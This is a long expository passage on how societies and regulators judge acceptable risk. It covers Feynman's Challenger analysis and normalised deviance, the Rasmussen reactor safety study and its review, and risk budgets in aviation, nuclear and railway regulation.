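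Fischhoff and colleagues went further in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued, as Hansson later did, that people accept a risk only as part of an option that also has benefits. If a safer drug becomes available, surgery that a patient would once have accepted may no longer be acceptable, even though its death rate has not changed. On this view, no single level of risk is acceptable for every decision, and past decisions can guide only people who face similar options.

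The book also criticised revealed preference for being conservative. The method takes existing economic and social arrangements as the standard, so a society that has long let factories poison poor neighbourhoods will appear highly tolerant of poison. The method also hides how few of the benefits may reach the people who bear the harm, as in Hansson's example of the Swedish factory.

### The seals on the Space Shuttle

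Starr inferred which risks were acceptable from the behaviour of a whole country. NASA, the American space agency, made a similar inference within one organisation, about a machine it had designed and studied itself.

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the Shuttle off the ground. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal these joints. On several earlier flights, gas had worn away part of a ring or blown past it, but those flights had returned safely and NASA had kept launching. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for the US president, called one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

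The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote the appendix *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* to its report. He found that NASA often cited an earlier flight with a known problem as a reason to fly with it again. This argument from precedent compares two nearly identical risks, so the comparison was suitable, but NASA had accepted the first risk without understanding it.

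The Shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to wear away, so each damaged ring showed that the design was not working as intended. The damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody knew why. NASA instead used the damage to judge how much the Shuttle could survive. Feynman compared this with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second.

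On one earlier flight the gas had worn through a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring did not fail until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case a lorry is too heavy or a beam has a hidden flaw. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

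NASA also had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion. But engineers had derived it by fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and the actual measurements were scattered widely around that curve, some at twice the predicted value. The model therefore gave little assurance that the next flight would be no worse than the last.

### Standards that moved with the damage

The Shuttle's main engines were another example, besides the seals. Turbopumps forced liquid fuel into them at high pressure, and the turbine blades in one of these pumps kept cracking. NASA had started with a strict rule borrowed from civil aviation, under which it would certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice that time without failure. Aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure.

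Inspectors found the earliest cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds, abandoning the margin of two. The cracks might have formed earlier, because the last inspection that found no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds.

Officials defended the system by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that the system might be safe, since a crack might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it between flights. But the evidence for this was weak, consisting of three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades. Each relaxation of the rule looked reasonable compared with the one before it, but together they left NASA with a much weaker standard for the engines than it had started with.

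### How likely was a disaster?

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman reports that the higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. There was a similar spread for the main engines alone:

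| Source of the estimate | Chance of mission failure caused by the engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The record of other rockets supported the engineers. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle carried two of these rockets, so its risk from them was about twice that of a single rocket.

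NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle must have a chance of success "very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, after 24 successes. Those successes gave little reason to prefer one estimate of the risk over the other. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 per cent. If the managers were right, it was almost 100 per cent. After those flights, someone who had begun by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' figure a 56 per cent chance of being correct.

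The damaged seals were better evidence, and they suggested that the risk was high. Feynman observed that a machine with a substantial chance of failing will usually have near misses before it fails. NASA had those near misses but counted them as successes. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, or about one for every 68 flights.

### How the damage became normal

Feynman suggested that the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep their funding, or believed their own figures because they had so little contact with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a sincere but disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

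Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find something unexpected, work out what seemed to have gone wrong, and try to fix it. The Shuttle would then fly again and return. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, this cycle led NASA to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Everybody came to expect damage that had once been surprising, so the next damaged ring was less alarming than the first.

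The organisation made it hard to see the whole pattern. The summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) on PSNet, an American patient safety website, describes knowledge split between groups that tended not to share it, and a culture of minimising or explaining away unwelcome results.

The evening before the launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call about the weather. The forecast was for an overnight low of 22°F (about −5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing, but they did not have enough data to convince NASA's managers that launching was unsafe. Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the company's objection.

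The earlier flights had shifted the burden of proof. NASA might once have asked its engineers to prove that flying with damaged seals was safe, but after years of doing it, the agency expected them to prove that it was unsafe. If Vaughan is right that the people involved were sincere, the case counts more heavily against the argument from tolerance than a cover-up would, because experts who knew about the danger and had every reason to avoid a disaster still came to accept a risk they should have rejected.

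The crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, and Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as though the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He thought McAuliffe probably had a better idea of the danger than the managers did. But anyone who relied on NASA's official figure would have agreed to a risk about a thousand times smaller than the real one. A statistician using Starr's method would still have recorded the flight as a voluntary risk.

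### When long tolerance is evidence

Starr's view is partly sensible, because tolerance is some evidence that a risk is acceptable. Nobody has time to re-examine every risk from the beginning. If millions of people have lived with something for decades and have had the chance to complain about it, they have probably noticed its more obvious drawbacks. A newcomer who calls it intolerable after thinking about it briefly may well have missed something they know.

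Passenger flying is a good example because airlines make so many flights that even a small change in the accident rate soon becomes visible. Crashes are easy to notice, and investigators usually find the cause. Passengers hear about crashes, and many can travel another way. Regulators change the rules when they find a fault. If the public is still content with the risk of flying, that is respectable evidence that the risk is acceptable, at least for people who get similar benefits from flying.

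The evidence weakens as these features disappear. Fallout had few of them, because nobody could identify its victims and most of them had not been born. NASA had plenty of information about its seals, but it had flown the Shuttle only 24 times and kept adjusting its standards to fit the damage. A record of tolerance is much weaker evidence when the people keeping it have stopped treating damage as a warning.

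Feynman found a better example within the Shuttle programme itself. A separate team tested the flight software as though it were a hostile customer, and treated every error it found as serious. It had found unexpected errors only about six times. Because the team had tried hard to make the software fail, this record was good evidence that the software worked. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as no longer necessary. Doing so would have removed what made the record convincing, and Feynman urged NASA to resist the suggestion.

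For rare catastrophes, the past record is weak evidence of how large the risk is, even when everybody is honest and attentive. A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has about a 60 per cent chance of not happening in fifty years. Most societies that ran such a risk for that long would see no disaster and would become used to tolerating the risk. To learn how large it was, they would have to study how the disaster could happen, because they would have no past disasters to count.

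## Reactor accidents compared with meteorites, 1975 to 1979

In the mid-1970s, about 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had ever had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. With no past disasters to count, analysts had to estimate the danger by calculating what might go wrong.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which had compared fallout with chest X-rays in the 1950s, ordered a study of the risk from reactor accidents in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over reactor regulation. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, aimed mainly to estimate the risk to the public realistically and to put it in perspective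 by comparing it with risks that people already faced.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. They had this conclusion in mind before anyone had done the calculations.

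### From a broken pipe to a probability

A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. The fuel can melt even after the reactor is shut down, because its radioactive atoms keep producing heat, so the plant still needs cooling water. Rasmussen's team had to work out how often the cooling would fail.

They used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to its possible causes. Engineers have records of how often individual pumps and valves break, so they can estimate the chance that a whole system will fail even if that system has never failed.

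Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year. Emergency cooling then fails if the power supply fails or if both of two pumps fail. The power supply has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and each pump a 1 in 10 chance, so the chance that both pumps fail is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. Adding the two causes together gives about a 1 in 50 chance that the emergency cooling fails. The yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is:

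1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one fire could disable both, the calculated probability of both failing is too low, as with Hansson's two safety valves.

Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the accident sequences it thought important and put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It then examined 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people nearby. The most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody. An accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more had a chance of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

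The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which made the chance of a meltdown at any of them 1 in 200 a year, or about 14 per cent over 30 years. The team also discussed the year 2000, when there might be 1,000 reactors. Simple multiplication would have given a 1 in 20 chance of a meltdown each year, but the team rejected this because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and reactors probably would too. That expectation was reasonable, but anyone who accepted the first 100 reactors because they compared well with other hazards had no risk estimate for the next 900.

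### The tables and charts

The executive summary, which was far more widely read than the technical volumes, set the 100 reactors beside other causes of sudden death. One table gave the yearly chance of a disaster in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 | 1 in 120 |
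| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Charts showed the same comparison as curves, plotting yearly frequency against the number of deaths. The curve for reactors lay far below those for air crashes, fires and dam failures, and close to the one for meteorites. Another table listed the yearly risks to individuals. Somebody living within 25 miles of a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of being killed by an accident there, while the average American had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor accident and a 1 in 2 million chance of being killed by lightning.

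Rasmussen's team said that it was not judging whether the nuclear risk was acceptable, and that a broader section of society should decide. But the main report also described the other hazards as risks that "society and individuals accept", so readers of the tables could easily conclude that the nuclear risk was acceptable too.

### Which hazards to compare

The team hoped to help the country decide how far to rely on nuclear power for its electricity. Deciding against a nuclear power station leaves the risk from meteorites unchanged, but it means building a coal, oil or gas plant or a hydroelectric dam, or using less electricity. A chart included dam failures, but the summary had no figures for deaths from coal, even though Starr had already compared nuclear power stations with conventional ones. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz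 and colleagues, 1978), the outside review that the NRC later ordered, recommended that the government carry out similar studies of other ways to generate electricity.

The omission may well have hurt the case for nuclear power. Rasmussen's team thought that reactors did less environmental damage than fossil-fuel plants in most respects, and coal smoke kills people even when there is no accident. A comparison with coal would have been harder to make than one with meteorites, but more relevant to the country's actual choice between energy sources.

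The curve for reactors was also incomplete because it left out sabotage. The team could find no convincing way to estimate how often anybody would try it. They believed that saboteurs would find it difficult to cause a large disaster, but readers could not judge from the charts whether that was right.

### Deaths at once and deaths years later

The tables and charts counted only deaths within about a year of an accident, so they left out deaths from cancers that radiation can cause decades later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in a footnote that it compared only early deaths because it had no comparable data on delayed illness from other kinds of accident.

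Counting only early deaths affects the hazards very differently. Air crashes, floods and meteorites kill nearly all their victims at once. For the 100 reactors, the team expected an average of 0.003 early deaths a year. It also expected each year of operation to add about 0.07 cancer deaths a year for some 30 years afterwards, or about 2 in all. The comparison therefore left out more than 99 per cent of the deaths the team itself expected from reactor accidents.

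The effect on the larger accidents was just as great. The team calculated that each year the 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident causing at least 170 cancer deaths a year, again for about 30 years, or roughly 5,000 deaths in total. The chance of an accident that would eventually kill more than 1,000 people was therefore at least 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the figure that matched the meteorites. This was still well below the chance for fires and explosions, but only five times lower than for air crashes.

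The summary did give the 170 deaths in a separate table, next to the 17,000 cancer deaths that would normally occur each year among the 10 million people exposed. The team pointed out that an increase of 1 per cent would be hard to detect. Libby had used the same kind of percentage for fallout, and it has the same weakness here, because the difficulty of detecting 5,000 deaths does not reduce their number.

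A cancer that kills somebody 30 years after an accident should arguably count for less than a crash that kills somebody immediately, because the crash victim usually loses more years of life. That could justify counting the cancer as, say, half or a quarter of a death, but the charts in effect counted it as zero.

### Counted and calculated frequencies

The charts showed every hazard as the same kind of line, but some lines came from records and others from calculations. The team's list of hurricanes covered 73 years and included 32 that had killed 11 people or more, so the frequency was 32 divided by 73, or 0.44 a year. The error in such a count is fairly easy to work out. The team estimated that a frequency based on 50 events could be about 30 per cent too high or too low. If it was based on a single event, the true figure could be almost five times higher or nearly twenty times lower.

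Because there were no accidents to count, the line for reactors depended on hundreds of failure rates, judgements about how operators would behave, and the assumption that nobody had overlooked an important way for a reactor to fail. Better data on pumps would make the failure rate for pumps more accurate, but it wouldn't reveal a type of failure that the analysis had left out. Yet according to the notes under the charts, the reactor frequencies could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, while the frequencies of the largest recorded disasters could be up to twenty times too high. A reader would have thought that the team knew the frequency of reactor accidents at least as well as that of the worst recorded hurricane.

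Some of the figures for other risks were partly calculated too. Aircraft rarely carried more than 350 people, so the team extended the curve for air crashes by estimating what would happen if an aircraft fell on a packed stadium. Large spills of chlorine from railway tank cars had killed one person in 50 years, and the figures for spills that killed hundreds came from a model. For meteorites, the team took one researcher's 1968 estimate for the whole world and divided it by 16, because the United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land. The famous match between reactors and meteorites was therefore between two calculations, and nobody could check either against an actual disaster.

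As with the Shuttle's first 24 flights, a clean record could provide only a rough check on the risk. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. The probability of such a record would be 74 per cent if each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per year, and 98.5 per cent if the chance were 1 in 20,000.

The best defense of the comparison is that it didn't need much precision. Rasmussen's team argued that an estimate of a very small risk could be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful. In the table, an air crash that kills 100 people is 50,000 times as likely as a reactor accident that quickly kills as many. Even if the reactor figure were a hundred times too low, air crashes would still be 500 times as likely. This is a good argument about early deaths, but it fails for accidents that eventually kill more than 1,000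 people. Reactors were only about five times less likely than aircraft to cause one of those, and the team's own margin of error was enough to close that gap.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics and defenders of the study. One of the seven was Frank von Hippel, who later repeated Sakharov's calculation.

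Lewis and colleagues called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and judged its method sound. They could not tell whether its figure for meltdowns was too high or too low. They were certain that the team had understated the margin of error, but could not say by how much. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about this.

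The reviewers found some errors that could make the study's figure too high and others that could make it too low. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values where it was unsure, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. But it had not dealt adequately with failures that share a cause. A fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama in 1975 had shown how serious these could be. The builders had broken rules that required them to keep certain cables apart so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both a safety system and its backup. The plant's staff saved the reactor, so the accident also showed why the study's figure might be too high.

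Lewis and colleagues criticized the summary more strongly. They thought it had a "generally soothing tone" and did not explain how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were. They also objected to the comparisons with cars, air travel and hurricanes, because none of these has the same pattern of risks and benefits as nuclear power. They added that people had sometimes misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, a judgment Rasmussen's team had expressly declined to make.

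### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement of January 1979. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and acknowledged that the summary might make reactors seem safer, compared with other risks, than the study justified. It also no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent copies of the statement to the judges in a licensing case.

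The NRC had helped create that impression in October 1975, when it announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The summary had applied that figure only to accidents that killed many people, and a footnote limited it to early deaths. The comparison reached the newspapers without either qualification.

But the NRC supported wider use of the study's method in regulation, and it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that rested on adequate data. A survey of its staff had found many documents that mentioned the study, but only three uses of it that needed to be reexamined.

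### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a small leak. The operators misunderstood the problem and made it worse. Part of the core melted, but very little radioactivity escaped.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to these dangers in its research and regulation. The accident's outcome also fitted the team's view that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. According to Wellock, the accident restored the study's reputation because the official inquiries that followed called for more analysis of this kind.

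The accident fitted less well with the estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in the few hundred reactor-years the industry had completed was only about 2 per cent. One accident can't settle the matter, but it is evidence against the view that the figure was much too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared Lewis's findings with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that Rasmussen's study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. If that applied to meltdowns, the chance of one so early would have been well under 1 per cent. The company was not disinterested, since it had helped Rasmussen's team work out the probabilities. Even so, it agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty, and thought the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

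During the 1980s the NRC came to rely on fault trees and event trees in licensing and in setting inspection priorities. It also returned to comparisons with everyday dangers when it adopted safety goals for reactors. The trees were most useful for comparing one weakness in a plant with another. For example, Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with certain valves contributed most to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. An engineer with a limited budget has to choose between fixing the valves and fixing something else. The two risk estimates come from the same kind of calculation, so an error common to both may not change which repair should come first.

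## Aviation, nuclear and railway rules that give each hazard a share of a total

A regulator who uses a risk budget first decides how much total risk an aircraft or a human life may carry, then gives each hazard a share. The total usually comes from an accident record or a death rate, so existing risk is still the benchmark. But a designer can't defend one hazard by pointing out that another is just as large, because both count toward the same limit.

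### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known risk budget comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, gives the history in an appendix. British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million for each hour of flight. They estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused about 10 per cent of these accidents. All the system faults on Concorde together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

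1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

To show that the aircraft met this limit, engineers would have had to calculate the probability of every dangerous fault and add them all up. The regulators decided that this was impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all control over its elevators, whatever faults cause it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. With a separate limit for each condition, engineers could check the elevators before analyzing everything else.

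The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and agreed common rules with European regulators later that decade. Less serious conditions have looser limits:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
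| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA calls a catastrophic condition that meets its limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. If an aircraft manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause nine catastrophes on average. This is the most the budget allows, and real aircraft should do better because many conditions will be well below their limits. Still, the manufacturer could truthfully describe each condition as extremely improbable while expecting several crashes.

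### A tenth of one per cent

The NRC's 1986 safety goals for American reactors are based on the risks that people living near a plant already face. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry had urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. Hossein Nourbakhsh's 2025 history for the agency, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the years of drafting that followed.

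The first goal is that people who live within a mile of a plant should have an average risk of dying soon after a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The second is that the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. A 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The final version used 10 miles, which was stricter because people 40 miles away would usually receive a small dose and bring the average down.

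In the 1980s about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed an individual risk, the yearly chance that the plant kills one given person, of:

- 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million, for early death
- 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000, for cancer

The first figure equals the risk of death by lightning given in the tables of Rasmussen's study. But the NRC used its figure to limit how much risk a plant could add, whereas Rasmussen's tables only compared risks.

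The agency also wanted a comparison with the alternatives, which Rasmussen's summary had lacked. In the 1983 version, the risk to society from nuclear power was to be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. It also "should not be a significant addition to other societal risks". A plant could fail the second test even if it was safer than a coal plant.

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had already estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, roughly a year's output from a large plant. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and preferably fewer than 2. As a sensible precaution, the committee based the limit on the low end of its coal estimate, since the high end could have allowed twenty times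 as many deaths.

### How big a share?

The death rates did not tell the NRC what percentage of them a reactor should be allowed to add. Many people in the industry thought 1 per cent more appropriate than 0.1 per cent. Others proposed limits on a different basis. Among them was Chauncey Starr, who by 1981 was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. He suggested an upper bound equal to the risks of ordinary life that people normally accept, and a much lower target for designers, set at a hundredth of the smallest natural risk that everybody faces. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, chose a figure in between:

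| Limit | Yearly risk of death to an individual |
|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound | 1 in 10,000 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC, cancer | 1 in 500,000 |
| NRC, early death | 1 in 2 million |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million |

These limits don't all apply to the same people. The Forum's limit covers the most exposed person near a plant, for example, while the NRC's cover an average person. But even Starr's two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and he justified both by comparing them with everyday risks. His upper bound would have let a plant add about a fifth to a neighbour's risk of accidental death.

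The NRC's percentage is best understood as a judgement about what counts as a significant addition. Most people would probably agree that raising someone's risk of accidental death by a thousandth is insignificant, at least if that person gets something in return. But as with fallout, the number of deaths also depends on how many people are exposed. If a million people live near enough to a plant to count towards the cancer goal, about 2,000 of them die of cancer each year anyway, and the goal allows the plant to add two more. The Forum's proposal was stricter because it also limited total deaths to 0.1 a year for a 1,000-megawatt plant.

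In its 1982 draft, the NRC still asked plants below the limit to make further improvements wherever these cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation they prevented (a person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). In the 1983 version, it dropped this request for plants that met all the numerical objectives. If a cheap valve could halve the risk of such a plant, the cost-benefit rule no longer gave the NRC a reason to ask for it, whereas British employers in the middle band that Wolff describes would have to fit it.

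NRC staff later wrote in a policy paper that the 1986 policy statement on the goals "was not a regulation", though it influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants need new safety equipment. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14300, to reconsider its assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. Abandoning that assumption could lower a plant's calculated cancer risk without any change to the plant or to the 0.1 per cent goal.

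### Twenty technical systems

EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes several ways to decide how much risk is tolerable. They include the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable and the German principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).

"Endogenous" has an unusual meaning here. It covers deaths that involve technology, including those from transport, machines at work, sport and home repairs, but not deaths from illness or birth defects. In rich countries this death rate is lowest among children between about 5 and 15, and the standard puts it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not raise it significantly. In practice, this means that the system may expose a person to a risk of death of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year:

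0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001

The usual explanation for dividing by twenty is that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, including the railway. If each posed its full share of the risk, the total would equal the reference rate.

Using the safest age group makes it harder to pick a comparison group that favors the railway. An engineer free to choose any group might pick one with many motorcyclists or people in dangerous jobs, which would give the railway a bigger share.

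But existing technologies already cause the deaths in the reference rate, so it is unclear how much of this budget is left. If people added twenty new systems, each at its limit, and kept all the old ones, the rate would double. The rule works as a budget only if the twenty shares include existing systems.

### At least as safe as the old railway

French railways use a rule called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one. Suppose a metro line kills three people a year in collisions and one at its doors. An automatic replacement that kills one in collisions and two at its doors would pass, although its doors are twice as dangerous, because total deaths fall from four to three.

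GAMAB is close to the plain argument from precedent, but when the new system replaces the old one, their risks are not added together. The city closes the old metro line, so that line's risk disappears. Hansson's objection about the chemical and the lightning does not apply, because the two lines are alternatives.

GAMAB offers less protection when the city keeps both lines. A second line as dangerous as the first passes the test, even though it doubles the expected deaths on the metro. Total deaths in the city might still fall if the new passengers would otherwise have driven, but GAMAB doesn't require anyone to check. A MEM limit on the whole metro would at least cap the risk to a passenger who used both lines.

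GAMAB also needs an existing system to compare with. The first railway of a new kind has no obvious equivalent, and its designers could choose to compare it with a tram or a high-speed train. For an ordinary replacement, though, the rule has an advantage over NASA's use of precedent. Each time NASA accepted damage to the Shuttle's seals or turbine blades, it lowered the standard for the next decision. GAMAB requires each replacement to match or improve on the safety of the system it replaces, so repeated use of the rule should make the railway safer.

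### Defending the total

A budget can divide a total fairly and still allow too much risk if the total is too high. In aviation, the total came from the accident record of the 1960s. The International Federation of Airworthiness also supports the total by noting that a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, which is "consistent with" an objective of one fatal accident per million flight hours.

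This is Starr's comparison with disease in another form, and it is misleading for most passengers because most of the risk of death in a long life comes in old age. A 30-year-old with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year has about a 1 in 9 million chance of dying in any given hour. If an accident killed everyone on board, an hour's flight at the old accident rate would add about nine times that risk. People might accept this for a quick journey, but the length of a human life is not a reason why they should.

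The FAA gives a better reason for keeping the limit when it writes that experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. Because airline crashes are very visible, this record of tolerance is fairly good evidence. But it supports the whole system of design rules, inspections and corrections, and can't show that one in a billion was the right figure. The FAA itself says its probability values are not goals for the accident rate.

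The reference rate for MEM is out of date. In much of western Europe, fewer than 2 in 10,000 children of the relevant age now die each year from all causes, including illness. The 1 in 100,000 that a railway may add is therefore a larger share of a child's actual risk than it was meant to be. Updating the rate would tighten the limit, which seems right if the purpose is to keep new technology from adding noticeably to existing danger.

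A budget tied to current death rates grows when other risks grow. If other accidents became twice as common, 0.1 per cent of that risk would also double, so a reactor could become more dangerous and still meet the NRC's goal, though its neighbours would have no reason to welcome the change. A regulator can avoid this by setting a fixed numerical limit, but must then justify the number without relying on the current death rate.

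### A thousand failure conditions

The number of shares matters as much as the total. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, reproduces the European explanation of the one-in-a-billion limit, which admits that regulators assumed a hundred catastrophic failure conditions "arbitrarily". An aircraft with a thousand of them, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk per flight hour of:

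1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is ten times the allowance for system faults. It also equals the rate of severe accidents from all causes, including weather and crew error, that the British regulators started from. Although every condition would pass its own test, the expected number of catastrophes for the imaginary fleet that flies 90 million hours would rise from 9 to 90.

The FAA also says that a calculated probability of up to three times the limit may still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all thousand conditions used this allowance, the total would be three in a million. An actual aircraft would be very unlikely to reach that total, since every condition would have to be at the maximum. But the argument for the limit depends on adding up the shares, and checking conditions one at a time would not reveal that the total was too high.

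Regulators could respond by cutting each share to one in 10 billion. They could also go back to adding up the actual probabilities, which would let designers allot more of the allowed risk to faults that are hard to prevent and less to those that are easy. This would divide the allowed risk better, but it requires the full calculation that the British regulators wanted to avoid.

A similar problem arises when several reactors share a site. The NRC's 1982 draft referred to the risk near a nuclear power plant "site", while the 1983 objectives for individuals and cancer referred to the risk near a plant. If four reactors each count as a plant and each adds the full 0.1 per cent allowed, together they add 0.4 per cent to the neighbours' risk from all other sources. A limit for the whole site would keep the total addition to 0.1 per cent, so each new reactor would reduce the share available to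 the others.

These calculations leave out some hazards. Like Rasmussen's team, the NRC excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA excludes some serious failures from its probability rules, such as an engine throwing out broken rotor parts, and covers them with separate design requirements. Excluding a hazard is reasonable when another rule controls it, but a plant or aircraft that meets its risk budget still carries the risks that the budget leaves out.

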